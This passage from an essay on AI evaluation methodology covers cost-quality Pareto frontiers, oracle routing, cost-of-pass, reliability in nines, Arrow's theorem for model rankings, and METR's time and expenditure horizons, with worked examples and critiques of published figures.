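| 2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 16.3 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 17.3 |

The approximation is much too low for 100 options, so the exact sums are needed. With two dimensions, an option on the frontier is in roughly the top 5%. With six, most options would be on the frontier even if their scores were random.

Real scores aren't independent, and the size of the frontier depends on how they are related. If the best models are also the fastest and most reliable, a few of them dominate the rest and the frontier shrinks. If every improvement on one dimension makes another worse, no option dominates any other and all 100 are on the frontier. *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018) shows that the number of points on the frontier grows like ln n when n points are scattered evenly over a square, but like the square root of n, which is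 far faster, when they are scattered over a disc. The difference arises because the edge of a disc forces a trade-off between the two dimensions.

Better models usually cost more, so we should expect a frontier of cost and quality to include more models than it would if the two were independent. Game Arena has six of its 39 models on the frontier, compared with about 4.3 expected under independence. Arena has nine of 49, compared with about 4.5. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the counts are small.

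Exact ties aside, adding a dimension can bring an option onto the frontier but can never remove one. A developer whose model is dominated on cost and accuracy can therefore keep adding dimensions until the model qualifies. Changing the measure of success can work as well. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

| Measure of success | Models on the frontier, cheapest first |
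|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed, against cost per success | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 |
| Share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, against cost per such task | GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 |

OpenAI makes both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and could cite the first frontier in favor of Sol and the second in favor of Astra. A chart that combined all the measures would have all four models on its frontier, so it would be less informative to a buyer than either of the simpler charts.

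Leaving out strong rivals, like adding dimensions, makes it easier for a model to reach the frontier. *Mint-Agent* (2026) introduces two finance models and places both on the frontier of a financial benchmark, carefully limiting the claim to the alternatives evaluated. But the developers ran the models on their own machines and estimated the costs from the prices of the models they had built on, so a customer might pay a different price. A useful frontier claim therefore specifies the dimensions, the rivals and the source of the prices. It is stronger if the developer chose all three before seeing the results.

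### Frontiers made by mixing models

A buyer can split tasks between options. Someone who sends a random half of their tasks to one agent and the rest to another will get the average of the two costs and the average of the two scores. Kapoor and colleagues therefore drew their frontiers with straight lines between options and dropped any option that fell below a line.

On HumanEval this removes the single attempt by GPT-4, which solved 89.6% of problems for $1.93. No other method in the table dominates it, but sending 76% of the problems to warming and 24% to escalation would cost the same and solve about 91.2%. HAL adds an imaginary agent that costs nothing and solves nothing, because a buyer can always choose to use no agent. As a result, the cheapest real agent isn't automatically on the frontier.

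Mixing options would shorten Arena's August 2026 frontier from nine options to about four: GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.2, Qwen3.8 Max and Claude Opus 5. The count is rough because Arena reports the median cost of a task, and the median cost of a mix isn't generally the weighted average of its options' medians. Arena also counts at most the first three tasks in each user's session, because later tasks cost more as the conversation grows.

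An average is useful only to someone with many tasks. A firm processing 10,000 invoices can split them between two agents and treat the mixture as a third agent, but a person with one important contract to check will get either the stronger agent or the weaker one.

### Choosing the best answer with an oracle

Choosing at random ignores anything the buyer knows about a task. A router is software that sends each task to the model most likely to do it well. The best imaginable router, called an oracle, is given each model's chance of success on each question in advance. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) used an oracle to estimate how well 21 models could do together on 16 benchmarks, from ten answers by each model to each question. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which builds routers, so they have an interest in showing that routing could achieve a lot.

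Their baseline was the best single model on each benchmark, which scored 82.4% on average. An oracle that chose one model for each question would score 88.8%, which they report as a 54% reduction in errors. It could also match the baseline's accuracy at 85% lower cost. Their larger figure, an 82% reduction in errors, comes from collecting all ten answers from every model and having a perfect judge pick a correct one if any exists, which raises the average score to 95.2%.

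The 82% figure needs two corrections. First, it is an average of percentage reductions in error, so a benchmark where accuracy rises from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% reduction. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a 73% reduction. Second, this comparison was not at matched cost, although the paper's abstract describes its comparisons that way. The average cost rose about 55-fold, from $0.17 to $9.34. Fowler and colleagues note that they used the most wasteful version of the method and expect that a system that stopped at the first correct answer would be cheaper.

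The deeper problem is that a perfect judge already knows the answers. If 21 models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 99.8% of the time. A perfect judge would always pick that right answer, so the group would score nearly 100%, while a user who had to choose among the answers would be right 25% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the perfect judge scored 100% with only one answer from each model. The best model scored 94% alone, so guessing doesn't explain most of that result, but it could easily account for some of the remaining six points.

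The oracle that chooses a model beforehand has a different weakness because researchers must estimate each model's chance of success from a few answers. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance on some question. After ten attempts each, the luckiest model will have succeeded about eight times, so an oracle score based on those samples would be about 79% when the true figure is 50%. Fowler and colleagues identified this bias and corrected for it. Without the correction, the oracle's average score would have been 89.4% instead of 88.8%, and its average cost would have been about 35% too low. But the correction is uncertain, because their simulations suggested that the bias follows a predictable pattern only with about 50 answers per question, and they had ten.

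Even a perfectly corrected oracle is only an upper limit for routers, because a router has to predict which model will do best. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 data sets. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All fell far short of the oracle, mainly because they often failed to pick the model that could answer the question.

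Users can get much closer to the perfect judge's score when they have a good way to check answers, as programmers often do, but the checker's mistakes can still lower the score. In the HumanEval experiment, the escalation system could use GPT-4 whenever a cheaper model's program failed the example tests, yet it solved 85.0% of problems, compared with 89.6% for GPT-4 alone. Some of the cheaper models' programs passed the example tests but failed the full ones. A claim about what users can get from several models should therefore be based on a working system, with the checker's errors reflected in the score and its fees included in the cost.

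## Choosing a single cost-adjusted number

Four options for the hypothetical models A and B are on the Pareto frontier: A at $1 per task, either model at $10, and B at $100. To choose among them, a buyer has to decide how much money a better score is worth. The formula for a single cost-adjusted number has that decision built in, so anyone who quotes the number should know what the formula assumes. In the formulas below, s(x) is the share of tasks a model solves with a budget of x dollars per task, and each model spends its whole budget.

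### A fixed budget or a fixed score

The simplest metric is s(x), the score at a fixed budget x. It misleads when users will spend much more or less than x and the curves cross between the two amounts, as the curves for A and B do at $10. Some evaluators avoid picking x by raising the budget until the score flattens. This gives about 62% for A but doesn't give a figure for B, whose score was still rising, by 25 points over the last tenfold increase in budget.

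The reverse metric fixes a target score and reports the smallest budget that reaches it:

budget needed for target t = smallest x for which s(x) ≥ t.

To reach 50%, A needs at most $1. B needs about $4.60, if its score rises evenly with each doubling of the budget between $1 and $10. Both models need $10 to reach 60%. B needs about $63 to reach 80%, and A doesn't reach 80% at any tested budget.

Under this metric, a score below the target counts as useless and a score above it counts as no better than the target. The metric suits a contract with a pass mark, and researchers also use it to track falling prices. It works poorly when a new model's main advantage is solving tasks that older models couldn't solve at any tested budget, as McFadyen and colleagues found for several generations of models. The older model then has no figure, so nobody can say how large the improvement was.

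### Returns to spending

A third metric is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in spending, which McFadyen and colleagues used to decide whether a curve had flattened:

return = [s(x₂) − s(x₁)] / log₁₀(x₂ / x₁).

A gains 10 points when the budget rises from $1 to $10 and 2 points from $10 to $100, while B gains 30 and then 25. If scores follow a power law, a better measure than points gained per tenfold increase in budget is elasticity, the change in log score divided by the change in log budget. Both measures assume that the curve has a regular shape between the tested budgets.

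Returns help in deciding whether to raise the budget for a model already in use, but they are a poor way to choose a model because they leave out how well it performed at the starting budget. If B had solved nothing at $1, its first return would have doubled to 60 points, and it would have scored higher on this metric despite performing worse.

### Value net of cost

If a solved task is worth V dollars to the user, the average value of an attempt after paying for it is

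net value = V × s(x) − x.

The best budget for each model is the one with the highest net value.

| Option | Score | Net value at V = $20 | At V = $200 | At V = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at $1 | 50% | $9 | $99 | $499 |
| B at $1 | 30% | $5 | $59 | $299 |
| A or B at $10 | 60% | $2 | $110 | $590 |
| A at $100 | 62% | −$88 | $24 | $520 |
| B at $100 | 85% | −$83 | $70 | $750 |

A buyer should switch between two options at the value of V where their net values are equal. For A at $1 and either model at $10, 0.5V − 1 = 0.6V − 10, so V = $90. For either model at $10 and B at $100, 0.6V − 10 = 0.85V − 100, so V = $360. A at $1 is therefore best below $90, although every option loses money below $2. Either model at $10 is best from $90 to $360, and B at $100 is best above $360.

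Dividing net value by V gives a cost-adjusted score, s(x) − x/V, which is the score a free model would need to be equally useful. At V = $1,000, A's best adjusted score is 59% and B's is 75%. At V = $20, they are 45% and 25%. Someone promoting either model can choose a V that gives it the higher score, so a report should give the break-even values and let readers supply their own V.

The formula also assumes that a failed attempt costs only its fee. If each failure also does L dollars of damage, the break-even points are still $90 and $360, but they apply to V + L instead of V. If a solved task is worth $50 and a failure does $400 of damage, B at $100 is the best of the options but still loses an average of $117.50 per task, so the buyer should use neither model.

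*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) extends this approach by pricing mistakes, delay and declining to answer. It found that reasoning models were the better choice for difficult mathematics questions once a mistake cost more than one cent. At that threshold, few buyers would need to estimate the price of a mistake carefully. The thresholds for A and B are much higher, so a rough guess at V could easily lead to the wrong choice.

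### Cost-of-pass

Many users can't say what a solved task is worth. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, asked instead what it costs to get one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance of success.

The formula assumes that the user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, that takes 1/p attempts on average. A at $1 needs two attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is $2. The cost-of-pass is $3.33 for B at $1, $16.67 for either model at $10, $117.65 for B at $100 and $161.29 for A at $100.

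Cost-of-pass therefore favours A at $1 by a wide margin, although only B solves at least 80% of the tasks in one attempt. Whether B's higher success rate matters depends on how often A succeeds when it tries again. If every task gives A an independent 50% chance, three attempts will solve 87.5% of tasks at an average cost of $1.75 per task, because the user stops after a success. Paying $100 for B would then be a waste of money. But if A always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, it will still have solved only 50% after a hundred attempts.

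Real models fall between these extremes, as Claude Fable 5 did in repeated attempts at the accounting tasks. A cost-of-pass calculated from a benchmark's average score doesn't show which tasks the model never solves.

Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating cost-of-pass separately for each problem. Cost-of-pass is infinite for a problem the model never solves, so they let a paid human expert take over wherever the expert is cheaper. The average then depends on the expert's pay as well as the model. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, OpenAI's o1 cost $2.85 per problem and DeepSeek-R1 cost $3.41. When Erol and colleagues substituted Indian pay rates for the expert, o1 cost $1.29 and DeepSeek-R1 cost $0.84. The models' answers were the same, but the ranking reversed because cheaper experts made failures less expensive. The original gap was also small enough to be due to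 chance.

They also tested majority voting with three and four votes and found no economic benefit on any of six benchmarks. This follows from the formula alone if each vote costs as much as an ordinary attempt. A vote among k answers can be right only if at least one of them is right, and the chance of that is at most k × p. The vote costs k times as much as a single attempt, so its cost-of-pass is at least as high. The formula assumes that users can recognise a correct answer, so this result is not a reason for users who can't to avoid voting.

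Cost-of-pass can also reward guessing. Erol and colleagues told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to pick options at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Its cost-of-pass was $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best model answering normally. A guesser has some chance of being right on every question, so its figure never includes the cost of the expert.

Among other remedies, they suggest a stricter standard, such as several correct answers in a row. That wouldn't be enough here, because the guesser has a 1 in 64 chance of getting three in a row, which would raise its cost to only about one cent. Including the cost of checking answers works much better. If each check costs $10, the guesser costs about $40 per correct answer, while a model that is right 75% of the time costs about $13 plus its own fees.

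### Paying to find the failures

Cost-of-pass treats failures as free to detect. With a checking cost of k dollars per attempt, it becomes

cost per solved task = (x + k) / p.

| Option | Free checks | $50 per check | $250 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at $1 | $2.00 | $102 | $502 |
| A or B at $10 | $16.67 | $100 | $433 |
| B at $100 | $117.65 | $176 | $412 |

A at $1 is cheapest if a check costs less than $44, the $10 options are cheapest if it costs between $44 and $206, and B at $100 is cheapest if it costs more than $206. A cheap model that often fails takes up a lot of the checker's time, so its advantage shrinks as checks become more expensive.

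Checking a model's output can cost more than producing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of misinformation written by AI, found that two cheap models each produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking one with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents. Web searches made up roughly two thirds of the average checking cost. Fact-checking may be an extreme case, since programmers can often run automatic tests for almost nothing.

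Checkers also make mistakes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) therefore calculates the cost of each *accepted* answer and, separately, how many accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. For A at $1, it accepts

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 52.5% of attempts,

and about 9.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. For B at $100, only 1.8% are wrong. At $50 per check, each accepted answer from A costs about $97.

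A second, independent check would cut A's share of wrong answers to 1.1%. It would also raise the cost to about $169 per accepted answer, even if it ran only on answers that had passed the first check. Independence is again a generous assumption, because an answer convincing enough to fool a checker once is likely to fool the same checker again.

Cost-of-pass and net value can rank the same options differently. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench with an AI critic that reviews the agent's work. One round of review gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per attempt, and two rounds gave 65.6% at $0.61, including the cost of the agent, the critic and any revisions. Cost per success rose from $0.75 to $0.93, so one round is better on cost-of-pass. But the second round added 2.9 percentage points for 14 cents more per attempt, so two rounds have the higher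 net value if a solved task is worth more than about $4.80. These figures are averages, and the effect varied between models. The second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

Even with checking costs included, cost-of-pass leaves out time, chance variation in cost, and the damage done by a failed attempt. A user who pays $2 per solved task on average will sometimes pay $6 or more. Trying again can't undo some failures, such as an agent booking the wrong flight. Erol and colleagues mention this example and suggest adding such losses to the cost.

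### Counting reliability in nines

Engineers often describe reliability by the number of nines in the success rate: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. For a success rate p,

nines = −log₁₀(1 − p).

Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. Going from 95% to 99% adds 0.70 nines, while going from 40% to 60% adds only 0.18.

The smaller gain in percentage points can matter more when a job has many steps that must all succeed. With 20 independent steps, a success rate of 95% per step completes the job 36% of the time, and 99% completes it 82% of the time. At 40% or 60% per step, the job practically never succeeds. The smaller gain can also matter more when people have to deal with every failure. On 1,000 invoices, going from 95% to 99% cuts the failures from 50 to 10, which may be few enough for one clerk to handle.

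But nines are the wrong scale if each solved task has the same value and failures are harmless. Going from 40% to 60% adds 200 solved tasks per thousand, while going from 95% to 99% adds only 40. A researcher collecting ideas for experiments would much prefer the first improvement.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that this choice of scale can determine whether cheap models appear to be catching up. Suppose a leading model improves from 90% to 99.9% while a cheap one improves from 60% to 99%. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 0.9, but grows from 0.6 nines to one. If both models keep improving towards 100%, the percentage gap must eventually close, but the gap in nines need not, because nines have no upper limit.

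Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants more of it to be right, so better models eventually make little difference to this engineer. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks at an acceptable error rate, and keeps benefiting from better models. The two engineers would be right to use different scales.

High reliability is also hard to measure. A model that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be reasonably sure that the success rate is above 99%, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. Marking errors also limit the measured rate, because if a benchmark wrongly fails 2% of correct answers, even a perfect model will score only 98%, or 1.7 nines.

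### Why no ranking of "more capable" is neutral

Each of these metrics weighs score against cost in its own way. We might hope for a neutral rule that combines all the dimensions to determine which model is more capable. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, examine the same problem for words such as "healthy" and "intelligent". If one person has a stronger heart and another has stronger muscles, which of them is healthier overall depends on how the two respects combine. Which model is more capable likewise depends on how the dimensions combine.

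They apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about combining voters' preferences. Replace the voters with dimensions and the candidates with models. Arrow's conditions then become:

- **Ranks only.** The rule uses the order of the models on each dimension, not the size of the gaps or comparisons between dimensions.
- **A full ranking.** The rule can compare any two models, and if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
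- **Any pattern.** The rule works whatever the order on each dimension.
- **Unanimity.** A model that beats another on every dimension beats it overall.
- **Independence.** The order of two models depends only on how those two perform.
- **No dictator.** No single dimension always decides the result.

With three or more models and at least two dimensions, no rule can meet all six conditions. Each condition looks reasonable alone, and a simple majority vote among the dimensions shows how they can conflict. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a case from the logic questions in MMLU, with three older models:

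| | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Seconds (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Length in bytes (lower is better) | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A majority vote across these three metrics therefore produces a cycle, with no best model. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

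Benchmarks that combine many tasks have the same problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task as a voter. Many leaderboards rank models by win rate, meaning how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. This always gives a full ranking, but it breaks the independence condition. In their example, three models compete on nine tasks:

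| Tasks | Original order, best first | Order after a fourth model joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. After model 4 joins, model 2 has 19 wins and model 1 has 16. (The paper's figure for model 1 is equivalent to 17, a slip that doesn't affect the order.) Model 2 moves ahead even though neither model's results have changed. A developer could exploit this by entering an extra model just to change the order of the others.

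Zhang and Hardt then looked for the additions that would most disrupt eleven real rankings. In more than half of them, adding weaker models could move a leading model by at least half the length of the list of leaders. They searched for the worst case, so this shows how fragile the rankings are, not how much they normally move.

Averaging scores avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the size of the gaps between models, but it makes the result depend on each task's scale. Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. On one leaderboard of 100 models, a model could move about 45 places even when at least half of each task's answers were left intact. An ordinary average gives every task a weight of one, but that weight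 isn't inherently correct. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that benchmark tasks, unlike voters, have no claim to equal treatment.

### Ways out of the impossibility

Arrow's theorem rules out only rankings that meet all six conditions, so a useful ranking has to give up at least one. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the first two are the best ones to give up.

Net value puts the dimensions on a comparable scale by converting solved tasks into dollars. The ranking is then consistent, but it depends on V. Quality, delay and mistakes can go into the same sum if someone states a price for each.

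**The weights should be stated.** If every dimension has a true zero, as cost and success rate do, a rule can multiply the dimensions together, with an exponent as the weight of each. Cost-of-pass does this, since it ranks models the same way as p¹ × x⁻¹, where p is the success rate and x is the cost. It treats doubling the success rate as exactly as good as halving the cost, which is a strong weighting even though it may look like none. For B at $100 to overtake A at $1, the exponent on p would have to rise from 1 to about 8.7.

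Stating the weights lets readers see how the result changes with other weights, though it doesn't make the chosen weights right. Fixing them before the tests, as with a primary metric, leaves a developer less room to pick a favourable formula. A cost-adjusted number is also weaker when it relies on prices the developer controls.

**The conflict may not arise in practice.** The theorem requires a rule that works for every possible pattern of results, and real results are often more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of the cases they examined, compared with 67% for random rankings. It did so in all cases with three measures of accuracy, which nearly always agree, but in only 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Majority voting is least dependable when the dimensions conflict, which is when people most want a ranking.

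Even a consistent ranking may not be neutral. On MMLU's questions about ageing, the vote among accuracy, time and length gave a consistent order but put the most accurate of three models last, because the two efficiency measures outvoted accuracy. When the vote gives no full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other or, failing that, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Buyers can then choose from that shortlist according to their own priorities.

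**One option is to accept that some pairs have no ranking.** The strictest version ranks one model above another only if the first dominates the second, which leads back to the Pareto frontier. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this leaves far too many pairs unranked to match how people use words like "healthy". They prefer to call such comparisons vague. On their view, several ways of combining the dimensions are acceptable, and "X is healthier than Y" is definitely true only if it is true under all of them.

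Buyers who can't name a figure for V can often give a range, which may be enough to choose a model. If a firm's tasks are worth between $400 and $2,000 each, B is better throughout that range, and the firm needn't be more precise. If they are worth between $50 and $500, A is better at the bottom of the range and B at the top. The firm then has to narrow the range or sort its tasks by value, because the range doesn't settle which model is more capable for the whole set.

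## Comparing a model with human experts

A claim that a model is "better than a human" should state what time and resources both the person and the model had. METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, illustrates why with seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as repairing a damaged language model or making a program run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts and ran AI agents on the same problems.

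| Total time per problem | Who scored higher |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents, with four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | The experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours | The experts, with twice the best agent's score |

The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is probably partly because people can finish little while they are still learning the problem. The experts then gained more from extra time. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, of which only the best counted, so the last row compares agents with the best of four people's working days, not with one person working for 32 hours. The experts could also use AI assistants, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of another coding benchmark.

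The eight-hour crossover is now out of date. METR later turned five of the problems into pass-or-fail tasks, with pass marks based on human results. In March 2026, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.5 passed one of them every time and each of the other four in at most half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, passed three of those four every time and the last one 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. But pass-or-fail results can't show where the new crossover is, or whether there still is one.

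### From human times to a time horizon

RE-Bench fixes the working time and compares scores. METR's time horizon instead uses the time people need as a measure of how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
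2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
3. A logistic curve, which falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer, is fitted to the results.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate.

The formula for the curve is

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where the fit determines h and β for each model. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving for 80% gives

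80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. People can therefore describe the same model as handling either two days of expert work or a morning's, depending on which success rate they use. If we take 16 hours as exact, the two horizons imply a β of about 0.85, and on the same curve the model would succeed on 64% of eight-hour tasks and 91% of one-hour tasks.

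The 50% horizon suits someone who can easily check results and try again. The 80% horizon is closer to what someone needs to hand over a task, though one failure in five is still a lot for unsupervised work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure.

Retries have the same limit here as on the accounting tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

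### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none is longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. If a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little data to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the result depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

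The error bars had already become very wide. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

In its March 2026 note, METR examined how much its own modelling choices affect these figures. The note came after a mistake was found in the curve fitting, and correcting it had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The next table shows how further changes would affect Opus 4.6's figures. Some of the values are approximate because they are calculated from percentages in the note.

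| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As published after the correction | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| Give all models the same slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Use only tasks that aren't public | 7 hours 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |

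The strangest result is in the second row, where counting the model's failures on easy tasks as successes shortens its 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few of them make the fitted slope shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 12-hour figure therefore depends partly on the model's occasional failures on short tasks.

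METR found that most reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon of recent models, often raise the 80% horizon, and stay within the published intervals. The version with a common slope best predicted results on unseen tasks, which is some reason to prefer its estimate of eight hours to the published twelve. But METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

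The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest probably include many whose times are too high by chance, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. But METR averages only successful human attempts, which biases the horizons downward, because people who give up on a hard task tend to be the ones who would have taken longest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Since some corrections raise the horizons and others lower them, I'd trust the interval more than any single figure inside it.

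Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. For AI models, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects claims about trends as well as comparisons between two models.

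In November 2026, METR updated its task set to include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the longer tasks extend the scale but don't make it much more exact.

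Models did worse on the judgement tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

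### Human hours, not running time

The hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time a human expert would need, though people often take them to be how long the model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may run for only a few hours on a 16-hour task. A model that runs all week may be repeating a fairly easy task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

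METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they know nothing about the project before they start, so someone who already knew the code would often be faster. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. The tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and, in the original set, automatic marking.

Models can perform far worse on ordinary work. Faisal describes calculations by the writer Ramez Naam from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Curve fitting can't explain so large a gap, but the companies' tasks and success standards differ from METR's, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the method.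 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Comparing people and agents in dollars

A time horizon doesn't measure what a model costs to run. At $150 an hour, a 16-hour task costs $2,400 of human labour. If retries are independent, a model that succeeds half the time is cheaper than the person only if each attempt, including the check, costs less than $1,200. METR's method caps tokens and time but doesn't tie the cap to what a person would cost. This matters mainly if the model's performance is still improving when its cost reaches that of the human labour.

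In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an agent make equal progress on a problem. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person does better on larger ones. The measure needs a problem with a continuous score, so that evaluators can see how much progress each extra dollar buys.

METR's first example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight powerful graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR chose the contest partly because progress had been regular and was fairly cheap to check.

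To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They remembered spending 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record, then scaled the estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. From the combined evidence, METR estimated about 16 hours per 1%, which it priced at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500.

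This is probably too low, because METR left out some of the work. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas during the year, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. That is more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors gave. METR didn't count this time, or the work behind published research that some records borrowed. It also left out computing costs, but these were only about $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor for all their records.

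For the agent curve, METR gave six models the code of record 78, from March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, including model fees and the cost of 32 graphics chips for experiments. METR had tried starting from a 2024 record, but Claude Opus 4.7 began applying improvements it had memorized from later records, so METR didn't use those runs as evidence. None of the models seemed to have information about records after number 78.

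If A(x) is the percentage improvement an agent has made after spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is where

A(x) = x / 2,500.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, which corresponds to an improvement of about 1.3%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made the program about 1.5% faster. At METR's rate, people would have achieved the same speedup for $3,750, and $10,000 of their time would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

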